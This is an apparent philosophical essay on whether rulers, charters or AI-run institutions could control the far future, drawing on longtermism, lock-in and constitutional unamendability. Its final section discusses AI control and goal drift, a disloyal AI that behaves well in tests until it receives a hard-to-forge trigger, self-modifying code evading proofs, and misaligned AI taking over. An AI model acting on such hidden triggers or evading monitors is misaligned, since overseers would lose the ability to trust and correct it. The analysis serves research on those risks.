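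The halving is a strong assumption. MacAskill gives good reasons for leaders to attempt something like it. Power helps people protect or promote whatever they value, and those who have it know that others want it. But past dictators had the same reasons, and the median autocratic regime still lasted only 14 years. A secure decade often brings a ruler closer to a succession crisis, which can raise the hazard rate. MacAskill's case that the future will be different rests mostly on technology, including AI systems that could enforce a constitution without ageing or dying.

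### When a difference stops mattering

Something a ruler creates can outlast the difference it makes. Suppose the founder's charter bans human cloning for a million years, but someone else would have imposed the same permanent ban a century later. His ban would then make a difference for only the first century. MacAskill's book covers this under "contingency", which Jakob explains as the question of how much of the time the same state of affairs would have existed anyway.

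In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney presents a model that allows for both ways a difference can end. Longtermism is roughly the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions might affect the far future. Tarsney asks whether this view is still defensible given how hard such effects are to predict.

In his main example, a philanthropic organisation has $1 million to give away. If it spends the money on public health, the expected benefit is 10,000 years of healthy life. It could instead try to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that ends human civilisation. If this grant makes the difference, an intelligent civilisation will exist a thousand years from now when otherwise none would.

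That difference lasts until what Tarsney calls an exogenous nullifying event, after which it no longer matters whether the grant worked. A negative event destroys the civilisation that the grant saved. A positive event creates a civilisation that would have filled the gap if humanity had died out, perhaps because another species on Earth evolves intelligence or aliens arrive.

Tarsney assumes that these events happen at a constant rate *r*, so the chance that the difference survives to time *t* is exp(−*rt*). The expected value of the grant is then

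*p* × ∫ *v*(*t*) exp(−*rt*) d*t*,

where *p* is the amount by which the grant raises the chance of survival and *v*(*t*) is the value that civilisation produces per year. He deliberately sets *p* very low, at 2 in 100 trillion.

The result depends heavily on whether people settle space. If they spread at a tenth of the speed of light, the number of stars they reach grows roughly with the cube of time. The grant then does more expected good than the public health spending as long as *r* is below about 0.000135 a year, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years. Tarsney considers this rate towards the high end of what is plausible. If people stay on Earth, *v* is constant and *r* must be below about 0.000000012 a year, or one event every 83 million years, which he calls extremely demanding.

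These thresholds also depend on the other assumptions. If the grant is 5,000 times more likely to make the difference, and civilisation produces 100 times as much value each year as it does today, the threshold on Earth rises to 0.006 a year, or about one event every 170 years. Tarsney also finds that accounting for uncertainty about *r* strengthens the case for the grant, though the case may then rely on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

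Tarsney keeps the rate constant partly for simplicity and partly to make the case for longtermism harder to make. The rate might fall over time, for example if settling other planets protected civilisation from local disasters. But he points out that people a hundred years ago could not have imagined most of the risks that worry us today, and new capabilities might bring new dangers. MacAskill's leaders face this problem too, because they can plan for rebellions and rival states, but it is much harder to plan for a threat nobody has thought of.

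A grant can be worth making without giving the donor any control. Someone who raises the chance of survival by 2 in 100 trillion can't reliably bring about anything, however much good she does in expectation. A supreme ruler might have a *p* close to 1, but she would also need exp(−*rt*) to stay high. At a rate of 0.000135 a year, the difference she made would have an 87 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years, a 26 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 and practically no chance of lasting a million. So a rate low enough to justify Tarsney's grant could still rule out control over the very distant future.

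### Whether effects wash out

Critics of longtermism often say that the effects of our actions "wash out" over time. This can mean that the effects disappear, or that they continue but nobody can tell whether they will be good or bad, so the possible benefits and harms roughly cancel in expectation.

Thorstad argues both that effects disappear and that they cancel out, and uses "washing out" only for the cancelling. His evidence that effects disappear includes research on wartime bombing. Hiroshima and Nagasaki were back to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Economists found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least heavily bombed areas of Japan and Vietnam half a century after the American bombing. Thorstad thinks that many effects people would have expected to last did not, though he doesn't claim that the atomic bombs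 had no lasting effects, since they ended a major war.

Thorstad uses the Roman destruction of Carthage to show how effects can cancel. The destruction plainly changed the course of Western history, but it is still hard to say whether the change was for the better. Similarly, a driver might crash into the future founder of a world government, or into her chief opponent. He adds that forecasters have a mixed record over 20 or 30 years, and he knows of no studies that test their accuracy over centuries, except in a few narrow scientific fields.

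Schwitzgebel makes the most sweeping version of the objection in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*. He holds that we can't justifiably believe that anything we could do now will have a non-negligible positive influence a billion or more years from now. Part of his case is the same multiplication as before. Even if humanity got through the next 10,000 years and then faced only a 1 per cent chance per million years of something undoing our good intentions, those intentions would have about a 0.004 per cent chance of surviving for a billion years. He is much less pessimistic about a thousand years. He also concedes that if we could obliterate the Earth, we could reasonably expect that to make the distant future much worse.

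Much of this debate is about whether we can make the far future *better*, which is harder than controlling some feature of it. A ruler who wants everyone in the year 3000 to speak her language needs the language to survive, but she does not need to know whether it will make people happier. Thorstad notes that a single quantity is easier to predict than overall value, which depends on many quantities. His argument about cancelling therefore counts more against our ability to control how well the future goes than against our ability to control one feature of it, but the evidence that effects disappear counts against both.

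Ignorance can still prevent control of a single feature. Tarsney distinguishes lacking the power to improve the far future from lacking the knowledge to do so, and thinks the lack of knowledge is the real problem. He suggests that someone who knew the chances of every consequence of every action could write a book of instructions for the world's key people and institutions, with enough new theorems and accurate predictions to persuade them to follow it. But for control in Chin and colleagues' sense, lacking the knowledge is nearly as bad as lacking the power. A ruler who can't tell which of her possible orders would preserve her language can't reliably preserve it, even if one of them would.

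In Forethought's essay, MacAskill replies that constant change in the past doesn't show that change will continue. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins and then settles into one slot. Past rulers died, could not fix the values of the next generation and could not build institutions that reliably pursued their goals. He thinks new technology could remove each of these limits. The analogy shows that a long period of change can end, but it gives no reason to think ours is about to, so the argument depends on the claims about technology.

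He also challenges people who believe that the effects of everything except human extinction fade over time. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if none did, he thinks there is around a 50 per cent chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect who occupies this region. Someone who thinks it matters which of these civilisations exists already accepts that events this century could predictably make the far future better or worse.

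### Effects that economists have traced over centuries

Some economists report effects that have lasted for centuries. In one of the best-known studies, published in 2011, Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon compared surveys of people living in Africa today with records of how many slaves traders had taken from each ethnic group. They found less trust among people whose ancestors' groups had lost the most. Other researchers have linked the plough to the division of labour between men and women, medieval pogroms to support for the Nazis, and colonial boundaries to poverty in Peru.

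Thorstad is cautious about this literature because such findings are few, several are controversial, and most concern events whose immediate effects were at least as important as the later ones. The slave trade, for example, killed and enslaved millions of people.

The studies also have a statistical problem, because they compare places, and neighbouring places tend to resemble each other for many reasons. A hundred neighbouring districts may therefore provide far less independent evidence than a hundred unrelated ones. In *The standard errors of persistence*, Kelly (2019) tested the effect of this resemblance by comparing pairs of variables made of random noise that was similar in nearby places. Even modest similarity between neighbours made unrelated variables look strongly connected. Kelly also examined 27 published studies of persistence.

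Conley and Kelly (2024) developed the critique further in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*. In one simulation, they scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave each town unrelated "historical" and "modern" values. With a common method that ignores the similarity between neighbours, 38 per cent of runs produced a *t*-statistic above 2, which researchers usually treat as significant, when only about 5 per cent should have.

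Conley and Kelly then re-examined a leading regression from each of 30 studies in major journals. Most of the studies had reported odds of around 1 in 1,000 or less of getting such a strong result by chance. Conley and Kelly adjusted for broad geographical trends, such as the gap between northern and southern Italy, and for the similarity between neighbouring places. After these adjustments, only 2 of the 30 effects were still significant at the 5 per cent level, and another 2 at the 10 per cent level.

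This seriously weakens the literature as a whole, but it does not show that the effects are absent. Conley and Kelly stress that they are not trying to disprove any individual study, and that other regressions in the same papers might hold up better. They think the legacy of history could be overwhelming or trivial, and that we can't tell which from the available data. Nunn and Wantchekon's result could therefore be correct, but the similarly strong statistics reported in many similar studies support it much less than they seemed to.

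If the slave trade did lower trust in the twenty-first century, it had lasting effects that the slave traders did not control. They wanted captives and money. They presumably never thought about how much people would trust their neighbours centuries later, so lower trust was not a goal they achieved.

Studies like these are also badly suited to detecting the effects of someone who ruled the whole world, because they compare places that an event affected heavily with places it affected less. If a ruler changed every place in the same way at once, there would be no difference to measure, however long the change lasted.

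## Whether control requires closing off later change

Something can last a long time even though people could end it whenever they liked. Britain has had a monarchy continuously since 1660, and at any time in the past century Parliament could have voted to abolish it. Writers on the long-run future are often interested in a stronger kind of persistence, which they call lock-in. If control over the far future requires lock-in, a ruler who leaves other outcomes within reach does not control that future, however long her arrangements last.

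### Three definitions of lock-in

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord describes lock-in as a state in which key aspects of civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". On this definition, a civilisation that could readily change those aspects would not be locked in, even if it never did so.

Karnofsky, in *Weak point in most important century*, focuses instead on duration. He defines lock-in as things like who is in power and which religions dominate staying fixed indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years. In *Here Are The Pathways*, the founder of Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, requires only that some feature of the world stay stable for centuries or longer, and admits that this is "a bit vague".

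In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a paper on artificial general intelligence, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that a feature of the future is locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer possibilities have more than a trivial probability afterwards. Suppose that four forms of world government each have a 25 per cent chance of being the one that exists in a million years. A war then raises the chance of one of them to 97 per cent and cuts the others to 1 per cent each. Lock-in happens at the time of the war, even if the winning form of government does not appear for another thousand years.

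The probabilities in this definition are those assigned by an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still cannot predict the weather or the DNA of people not yet born. People living through the war would lack this observer's knowledge, so they could be unsure whether the war had locked anything in.

In Forethought's essay, MacAskill objects to defining lock-in as a state that society cannot escape. Rulers might keep shaping society in a certain way forever, even though they could change their minds and alter it. He considers this one of the central cases of lock-in, but Ord's definition seems to exclude it. Finnveden and colleagues add that Ord's definition requires deciding which options each person or machine has. This is hard when someone has built a machine with a preference against a certain change. The machine has the means to make the change but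 will never want to, so it is unclear whether the change is possible.

Defining lock-in as a state that very probably persists requires a standard for what counts as the same state. A very loose standard would count a society as locked in because it still had laws, even if it had replaced every one of them, while a very strict standard would miss a society trapped in an endless cycle of boom and bust. MacAskill is more troubled by events that determine much of the future without producing any lasting state. He imagines that either the United States or China becomes dominant after the invention of superintelligent AI. Either country might then change its system of government dramatically, but which one became dominant could still affect the far future.

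He prefers the definition based on uncertainty, though he points out that it draws no sharp line, since nobody has specified how much uncertainty is "notable". On this definition, lock-in is a large amount of predictable path-dependence, meaning that the long-run outcome depends on earlier events that could easily have gone another way. Finnveden and colleagues concede that their own definition does not distinguish someone who rashly fixes today's best guess about society from a thoughtful society that could still change its mind but is unlikely to, because it has already reflected so much.

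A further difficulty is that a ruler can control the world's religion without locking it in. Suppose two permanent rulers have exactly the same powers. One is so set in its ways that a well-informed observer could predict the world's official religion in a million years. The other picks a new religion every century on a whim. Only the predictable ruler has locked in the world's religion, but both have the same control over it. Control requires that the religion a ruler chooses reliably becomes the official one, whether or not anyone can guess the choice in advance.

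### Rulers who could still change course

Stability can also be relative. Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution whose values can change only through certain people's decisions, which makes it stable against everything else.

In the permanent ruler's world, only the ruler can still bring about other outcomes. Since control includes the ability to change one's choice, this is the clearest case of control among the four. The ruler would have less control if it also closed off those outcomes for itself.

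Whoever controls the long-run future must prevent other people from overriding that control, but need not make anything else impossible for them. If a province writes its own laws and a ruler could strike them down, the province can still reach any outcome the ruler will tolerate. A ruler might even use its power only to keep other people's options open.

Someone can also control an outcome that other people *could* reverse, as long as they reliably won't. A person who chose which side of the road a new country drives on has some control of this kind if later generations keep to it because switching costs too much, but not if they merely happen to agree with her. So control doesn't strictly require making later change impossible, even for other people, although over a million years it may be hard to find anything else that is reliable enough.

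MacAskill agrees that a global dictatorship need not settle the future, because the dictator might later give up power or reflect at length on what to value. He still thinks its arrival would have lasting effects, partly because a dictator need never hear opposing arguments. The lack of opposition can weaken control as well as moral judgement, because a ruler who is free to change a policy also needs to find out when it is failing. In 1958 and 1959, Chinese officials reported grain harvests far larger than the real ones, and the government went on taking grain from starving villages. Mao Zedong could have changed the policy at any time, but the people around him had good reason not to tell him why he should.

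### Closing off the future with nobody in charge

Closing off later change isn't sufficient for control either. In the accident, a false alarm led to a war, and nobody chose the result. Even if one officer could have prevented the war by reporting that the alarm was false, he did not know it was, so he could not reliably have chosen between the two futures.

Finnveden and colleagues count human extinction as lock-in, and it would count whether a war or an asteroid caused it. In their other example, which involves no catastrophe, many independent groups set out to settle space in different directions and eventually become too scattered for anyone to coordinate them again. A single government for everyone descended from people on Earth is then permanently infeasible.

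Each of these groups might have preferred to keep such a government possible. But if one group had stayed, the rest would still have left, so no single group controlled whether the scattering happened. Now suppose a world government had sent out all the ships to make any later world government impossible. That government would have controlled one feature of the long-run future. But the ships, routes and result could be the same in both cases, so an observer who saw only what became unreachable could not tell which had happened.

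Settlement could produce a similar result if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack. MacAskill suggests that groups could then keep whatever they first acquired, whether by arriving first or by winning an auction. Each group would have lasting control of its own territory. Anyone who designed the auction might also have controlled part of the overall division of territory, but nobody would have controlled it if there was only a scramble.

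Lock-in can also happen gradually. In *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill notes that various bad forms of it could come about this way, without anyone starting out with a grand long-term plan. Finnveden and colleagues give a simple reason to expect society to settle into some stable state eventually. If the chance of entering one is fixed at, say, 0.1 per cent a year, and society never leaves it, there is a 63 per cent chance of having entered one within a thousand years and a better than 99.99 per cent chance within ten thousand. The same arithmetic that made a regime unlikely to last makes eventual permanence likely here. The argument assumes that the chance stays above zero and that society can't leave the stable state, neither of which is certain. It also doesn't show who, if anyone, will choose that state.

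### Whether the founder controlled the future

The founder's charter determines something about the year 3000, but it is less clear that he controlled it. People often determine things they do not control. The Moscow coup plotters of 1991, for example, hastened the break-up of the Soviet Union while trying to prevent it.

The founder had much more control than the plotters. He chose the charter from several options, he could have torn up the draft at any time before midnight, and the charter he chose reliably took effect. The only part of control he lacked was the ability to reverse his choice afterwards.

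Whether that counts against him depends on what he is supposed to have controlled. Suppose a driver on a long, straight, empty road wedges the accelerator and the steering wheel in place and climbs into the back seat. He no longer controls the car. But if he could be sure that it would reach the town at the end of the road, he controlled where it would end up at the moment he wedged the wheel. Similarly, the founder controlled one feature of the long-run future on the day he ruled, and nobody has controlled it since. The ability to change a choice has to exist when someone makes it, but it doesn't have to last as long as the outcome.

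The founder controlled a single feature, which he presumably cared about for the sake of something else. If he banned human cloning to protect human dignity, and the ban later prevents a treatment that dignity seems to require, he will have controlled whether cloning is allowed but not whether dignity is protected. The permanent ruler could repeal the ban in that situation.

The charter may also fail to settle what the founder thought it settled. Finnveden and colleagues observe that we can't work out what the Bible's authors would have thought about the dilemmas that new technologies create, because they recorded too little detail about their views. If someone in the year 3000 copies a person's brain into a computer, the machines that enforce the founder's charter will have to decide whether this counts as cloning. If an accident of wording produces an answer he would have hated, the charter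 will have determined the outcome, but he will not have controlled it. So the founder needs to leave behind his intentions as well as his words, and the further ahead he wants control, the more new cases his intentions must cover.

MacAskill thinks the American founders may turn out to have steered the long-term future. If the United States wins a race to superintelligence, and AI systems then enforce institutions based on the Constitution's liberal ideals, the far future will have gone in a direction the founders would have preferred. That would be an extraordinary amount of influence but hardly control, since no one in 1787 could have reliably arranged for the country to win such a race, or known there might be one.

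### Power that can give itself away

The founder's act raises an old puzzle. A ruler with unlimited power should be able to give up part of it for good. If she can, she may not have unlimited power tomorrow, and if she can't, her power is already limited.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed the puzzle in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), using the British Parliament as his example. He distinguished two kinds of legal omnipotence. A parliament with *continuing* omnipotence is never bound by legal limits, including any in its own earlier laws, so it cannot prevent its successors from repealing its laws. A parliament with *self-embracing* omnipotence can limit its successors irrevocably, but it can use that power to the full only once. Hart compared them with two ideas of God, one who always has the same powers and cannot reduce them, and one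 who can destroy his own omnipotence.

Earlier theorists wrote as if logic required a sovereign parliament to be of the continuing kind. Hart thought that logic required neither kind, and that the kind a country had depended, as an empirical matter, on the rule its courts accepted. In Britain, that rule was continuing omnipotence. He allowed that Parliament might still change the "manner and form" of legislation, for instance by requiring a referendum before anyone could repeal a certain law. Later parliaments could still legislate on any subject, but with more difficulty. According to *Modelling Fundamental Legal Change* (2015), the jurist A. V. Dicey thought that Parliament could also abdicate, as long as it handed over all its power and the next sovereign had continuing power.

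It is not obvious whether an omnipotent being that can limit its own power is greater than one that cannot. Suber, in *Self-Application*, cites Pliny the Elder's view that mortals were freer than the gods because mortals could kill themselves. Lebens (2023), in *Omnipotence*, considers the ability to limit one's own power a vulnerability, and disagrees with the philosophers Richard Swinburne and Dean Zimmerman, who think an omnipotent being should have it.

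The ability to bind oneself can both extend control over the future and destroy it. A ruler who can bind herself can settle today what will happen in the year 3000, even if she later becomes weak, foolish or corrupt, but she could also give up all her power in one bad decision. A ruler with only continuing power, who cannot bind herself, avoids that risk. However, she can never make a promise about the year 3000 that she will be unable to break, so she has to be there to keep it.

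The permanent ruler can give its power away, so its power is self-embracing, but only the founder actually uses power in that way. At noon on their first day, the two might have had the same powers and the same choice of plans. If so, they had the same control at noon, although only the founder went on to close off an outcome for everyone. A person in control can therefore close off outcomes, and doing so is one way to make an outcome reliable, but it isn't part of what being in control means.

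The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross doubted that a legal power could validly change itself. Suppose a constitution requires three-quarters of the states to approve any amendment, and three-quarters approve a new rule that requires only two-thirds. The new rule gets its authority from the old one, yet contradicts it about what makes an amendment valid. Ross concluded that such an amendment was logically, and so legally, impossible. Suber accepts that the paradox is serious, but points out that 47 American states had amended their amending clauses and that no court had struck down any of the changes. He concludes that law can be valid despite a contradiction, because law is whatever people accept as law.

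We can learn little about the founder from this record, as Suber recognises in *Omnipotence and Immutability*. The states changed their rules for making changes, but it doesn't follow that they could have made any rule permanent.

### Constitutional clauses that forbid amendment

Many countries have tried to make some of their laws unchangeable, which Hart thought the British Parliament could not do. Yaniv Roznai's *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability* reports that 17 per cent of constitutions adopted between 1789 and 1944 contained unamendable provisions. The share rose to 27 per cent for 1945 to 1988 and 53 per cent for 1989 to 2013. In several countries, including India, Turkey and Brazil, courts can strike down amendments that violate such limits.

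Garlicki and Roznai (2019), in *Introduction*, suggest that the most famous example of an unamendable provision is Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law of 1949. It forbids amendments that would affect the division of the country into states, the states' role in making laws, or certain basic principles, including human dignity and democracy. The drafters had in mind the Weimar Republic, whose parliament passed the Enabling Act in 1933 by the two-thirds majority required for constitutional amendments. The Weimar constitution protected no principle from such a majority.

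Suber distinguishes between clauses that protect only other provisions from amendment and clauses that also protect themselves. The American constitution says that no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, but nothing in the text protects that sentence. Perhaps an ordinary amendment could delete it, and a second amendment could then take away the vote. Judges may be tempted to read such clauses as protecting themselves by implication, since they would otherwise be much less useful. Roznai (2014) finds that most of the world's unamendable provisions do not expressly protect themselves, and that in practice people can amend them.

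In 1989, Portugal's parliament amended a list of principles that the constitution required every later amendment to respect. The list dated from 1976, after a left-wing revolution, and had included collective ownership of the main means of production. A court can also stop enforcing a permanent clause. The constitution of Honduras barred presidents from ever serving a second term and declared that ban unamendable. Nobody amended it, but in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the ban did not apply, and President Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term two years later.

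Force can make a constitutional clause irrelevant without changing its text. Ukraine's constitution forbids amendments that would violate the country's territorial integrity. *The Eternal Territory?* (2019) examines this provision in light of the Crimean crisis. The clause could prevent Ukraine's own parliament from lawfully giving up the territory, but it couldn't stop Russia from annexing Crimea in March 2014.

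Germany's clause is still in force after 77 years, which is longer than most autocracies have lasted. It is hard to know how much the clause has helped to preserve democracy and the states, because no strong movement has tried to abolish either since 1949. The Basic Law also allows its own replacement. Under Article 146, it will cease to apply if the German people freely adopt a new constitution.

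All these clauses depend on people continuing to accept them. Hart observed that people are always physically and psychologically able to break a rule, and that a rule ceases to exist if enough of them break it for long enough. Suber likewise uses "immutable" to mean only that a rule cannot be changed legally, since a revolution is always possible. An unamendable clause can make an outcome more reliable by making change slower, harder and more obviously illegitimate. But it cannot survive without acceptance as the founder's charter can, because machines enforce the charter whether or not anyone still accepts it. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI could make such enforcement feasible.

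A ruler might prevent itself from changing course by editing its own mind instead of passing a law. MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to edit their own beliefs and preferences. A religious zealot might choose to remain certain whatever the evidence, or to want to obey a particular teacher and to keep wanting to. A permanent ruler that did this would be like the founder, except that it would still be alive after making its decision. It would still command every army and could issue any order, but it would never again want to issue most of them.

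### Verdicts on the four cases

The cases come out differently depending on which definition of lock-in one uses, and on whether control must last as long as its outcome.

| Case | Has supreme power at some time | Keeps it | Closes off later change | Is there lock-in? | Did anyone control the long-run future? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler for a day | Yes | No | No | No, on any of the definitions | No, if she could not have made her power or its effects last. If she could have, then yes at noon by Chin and colleagues' definition, but no by the argument against momentary power |
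| Founder | Yes | No | Yes, for everyone including himself | Yes, of one feature, on any of the definitions | Yes, he controlled that feature on the day he ruled. Someone who thinks control must last as long as the outcome would say that he only determined it |
| Permanent ruler | Yes | Yes | For others only | Ord: apparently not, if the ruler's own options count. MacAskill: yes, if it could change course but never will. Finnveden and colleagues: only for features that have become predictable | Yes, and over the future generally, as long as it can still change its goals |
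| Accident | No | No | Yes, for everyone | Yes for Ord and for Finnveden and colleagues. For Karnofsky, only if the resulting state of society lasts | No |

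## Whether advanced AI could make control last indefinitely

No one has ever ruled like the permanent ruler or left a charter like the founder's. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make something close to either feasible. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Their argument has four steps.

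1. People could store a detailed goal for millions of years without losing any of it.
2. They could build institutions out of AI systems that competently pursue the goal.
3. These institutions could prevent the goal from drifting as the AI systems learned and the world changed.
4. An institution that already dominated the world could survive natural disasters and suppress rivals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

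They claim only that people could do this, given enough investment and, for the last step, an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance. They say much less about how likely anyone is to try. Their argument doesn't require AI that is smarter than people. They also accept that suitable systems might arrive some time after the first AGI.

### What ended earlier regimes

The median autocratic regime since 1946 lasted 14 years, which seems to count against the idea that advanced AI could make control last indefinitely. Finnveden and colleagues reply that regimes have ended for particular reasons, and that AI might remove several of them.

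Regimes change partly because rulers die and their successors think differently. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Formation Research makes a similar point about North Korea, where the regime tried to keep its ideology intact but each new leader differed in personality, health and ability. An AI system would not age, and copies in many places would protect it from accidents and assassins. New medicine might also stop human rulers from ageing.

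Ending ageing might do more to preserve rulers' goals than to keep the rulers in power. An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which *AGI and Lock-in* also cites, suggests that the average dictator would rule for only four more years if nobody aged, presumably because most dictators lose power for other reasons. Ending ageing would help a ruler much more if nobody could overthrow them, since ageing would then be one of the few dangers left.

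Revolts often succeed because soldiers and police join them or refuse to stop them. If a regime had loyal AI systems do the work of soldiers, police and officials, there would be nobody in those jobs to defect. Rebels could still try to defeat the regime by force, but they would have little chance if its advantage in AI and weapons were large enough.

Foreigners have ended many other regimes. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish invaders and their local allies conquered it. Foreigners can also unsettle a regime without invading. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people in freer societies were obviously richer and happier. AI does not by itself remove this threat, though a world government would. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such a government would be feasible if enough of the world wanted it.

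New technology can change which values succeed. Agriculture brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would disappear if society reached technological maturity, the point at which it has invented everything important. In Forethought's essay, MacAskill adds that invention would slow down even before then, and that AI could help leaders foresee any remaining upheavals. But he also expects AGI to bring explosive technological progress first, so a new regime would have to survive what might be the most disruptive period in history before technological change slowed.

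### Storing a goal for a billion years

A weakness of the founder's charter was that its machines might have to apply his words to cases he never imagined. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes storing a mind as well as a text. The mind could be an emulation (a working copy of a human brain on a computer) or an AI system that had discussed difficult cases at length with the people whose goal it was meant to preserve. When a new case came up, the institution could ask it what those people would have wanted.

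A computer stores such a mind as bits, and faulty hardware or cosmic rays occasionally flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. The simplest protection is to keep several copies of each bit and regularly reset them all to the majority value. For a reader who doubted that this could work over very long periods, Finnveden worked through the example of preserving a petabyte (a million gigabytes) for a billion years. He assumed that each bit has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping per day and that the computer resets the copies daily.

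| Copies of each bit | Flips needed on one day to corrupt it | Result after a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Any given bit has only a 0.4% chance of never having flipped |
| 3 | 2 | A million or two errors in the petabyte |
| 5 | 3 | A 99.99% chance of no errors at all |

With three copies, any of three pairs could flip on the same day, so the chance of corrupting a particular bit is about 3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)², or 7 × 10⁻²², per day. Over 365 billion days this adds up to about 1 in 4 billion, which is negligible for one bit but not for a petabyte, which contains 8,000 trillion bits. Keeping five copies would be enough to solve the problem.

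These copies would not survive a fire in the building, so Finnveden also considers keeping the whole set in five distant places. If each place has a 0.1 per cent chance of an accident per day, and the institution replaces whatever it loses within a day, there is a 99.96 per cent chance that at least one set will be working at all times. This takes 25 times the original storage, which is a small amount for protecting the minds of a few decision-makers.

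The calculation assumes that a functioning civilisation keeps supplying electricity and new hardware, and that errors are independent. Under these assumptions, redundancy can protect computation as well as storage. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, a computation of *w* steps can be run at a constant error rate in about *w* log *w* steps, so the extra work per step grows only slowly as the computation gets longer.

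Formation Research accepts this step, and it seems the most secure of the four. But error correction works because every bit has a correct value, which the other copies can supply. There may be no correct answer about what a goal implies in a world that the people who set it never saw. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that error correction does nothing about changes that arise when a computer processes its data correctly.

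### Building institutions that pursue the goal

A stored goal has no effect unless something acts on it. Finnveden and colleagues say that nobody has solved the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, but they expect that AI systems could eventually be much more dependable than human officials. Designers might leave out competing desires, such as those for status or survival, test the same system in many simulated crises, and perhaps read its thoughts. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse likewise expect permanent loyalty to be significantly easier to ensure in AI supporters than in human ones.

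Lasting control also requires only a fairly easy version of alignment, according to Finnveden and colleagues. The AI systems need to be only about as capable as humans. They can be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban faster but less reliable ones. Their goals can differ slightly from the intended ones. For example, a system that enforces a ban on certain weapons can misjudge a few borderline cases as long as it stops the clear violations.

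Part of this advantage is available only to an institution that already dominates. Before then, a group that spends ten years making its AI trustworthy may lose to one that spends two. If an institution becomes dominant by winning a race to build powerful AI, it will either have solved the harder problem of making its AI trustworthy quickly or have won without solving it. An institution that the major powers set up by agreement might avoid such a race.

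Finnveden and colleagues think that if alignment fails, misaligned AI systems are more likely to end up ruling the world than ordinary politics is to return. So an objection that alignment would fail may show that people can't control the long-run future without ruling out control by AI systems. However, a misaligned system would have a similar problem if it wanted to build successors that shared its goals.

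### Keeping the goal from drifting

An AI system that runs an institution has to keep learning, and learning might change its goals. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and an AI system's goals may be too. Such goals would be harder to protect than goals stored in a separate file that learning never touched, which the institution could preserve with error correction. A goal can also change when the system's understanding of its concepts changes. A system that must protect every "person" may come to understand that word differently after meeting its first brain emulation.

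Finnveden and colleagues suggest several defences against drift. For an important decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original mind, which has had no time to drift, and tell it only what it needs to know. Since the briefing might influence the verdict, the institution could brief several copies differently, vary the order of the arguments and let the copies compare conclusions. For routine work, it could reset the systems as often as it liked. If an AI system needed years of experience to do its research, copies that had spent much less time on the subject could supervise it and would have to approve each new design.

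MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution in place of the Supreme Court. But Madison died in 1836, so his ghost would need to learn a great deal before it could rule on a case about AI, and by then it might no longer think like Madison. Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving a less informed copy a faithful summary of the new opinion and checking whether the copy would say that the opinion broke a rule it never wanted broken. But an uninformed Madison might object in this way to some opinions that he would accept, with good reason, if he knew more.

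Majority voting can remove random drift. If each of five copies has an independent 1 per cent chance of misjudging a case, most of them will be wrong in only about 1 case in 100,000. But copies of the same mind are likely to share weaknesses. If 1 case in 1,000 contains an argument that misleads all of them, the majority will be wrong about 100 times as often, and adding more voters will barely help. If the institution made one such decision a year, it would make around 1,000 wrong decisions in a million years, and any of them might change the goal itself.

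*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of using AI to check AI. If a system and its auditor share assumptions, they share blind spots, and the audit creates false confidence. The paper also treats alignment as something that needs continuing maintenance and decays unless institutions keep improving their ability to steer. The paper is about oversight in an economy that still includes people, so its criticism does not apply directly to an institution made of AI. Finnveden and colleagues could accept the need for maintenance and assign it to AI systems, but those systems would need to differ enough from the ones they check to catch their mistakes.

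A disloyal system might also behave well in every test and wait for a signal that its testers could not produce. Some signals are easy to recognise but very hard to generate, such as the prime factors of a very large number. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests supervising a system more closely whenever it receives such an input, and using tools that reveal its reasoning. It is uncertain how well these tools will work on such complex systems.

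The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of this kind is impossible. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his argument. He compares a guarantee of permanent AI safety to a perpetual motion machine. Such a guarantee would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a single bug. He argues that mathematical proofs about software can approach certainty but never reach it, especially for software that modifies itself. Such software could even store parts of its code elsewhere in the world, where a proof about the original program would not cover them.

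Yampolskiy's objection is a good argument against guarantees, but Finnveden and colleagues claim only a high probability. Aircraft fly safely with imperfect software because other systems catch many of the failures. The institution Finnveden and colleagues propose could also forbid its AI systems to modify themselves. The objection is more serious for an institution that wants its systems to keep improving, because it would have to trust each generation to build the next.

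*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses that problem as it applies to American commitments to use advanced AI with restraint. An AI system that would never help the United States trample on others might still help to build a successor that would, so the commitment would have to cover how each system builds the next one. Steering AI behaviour is already difficult, and making that behaviour persist across many generations of systems would presumably be harder. It would also mean suppressing people's ability to modify the system's goals, an ability many researchers consider necessary for preventing accidents. A mistake in the first version could then persist along with the intended behaviour.

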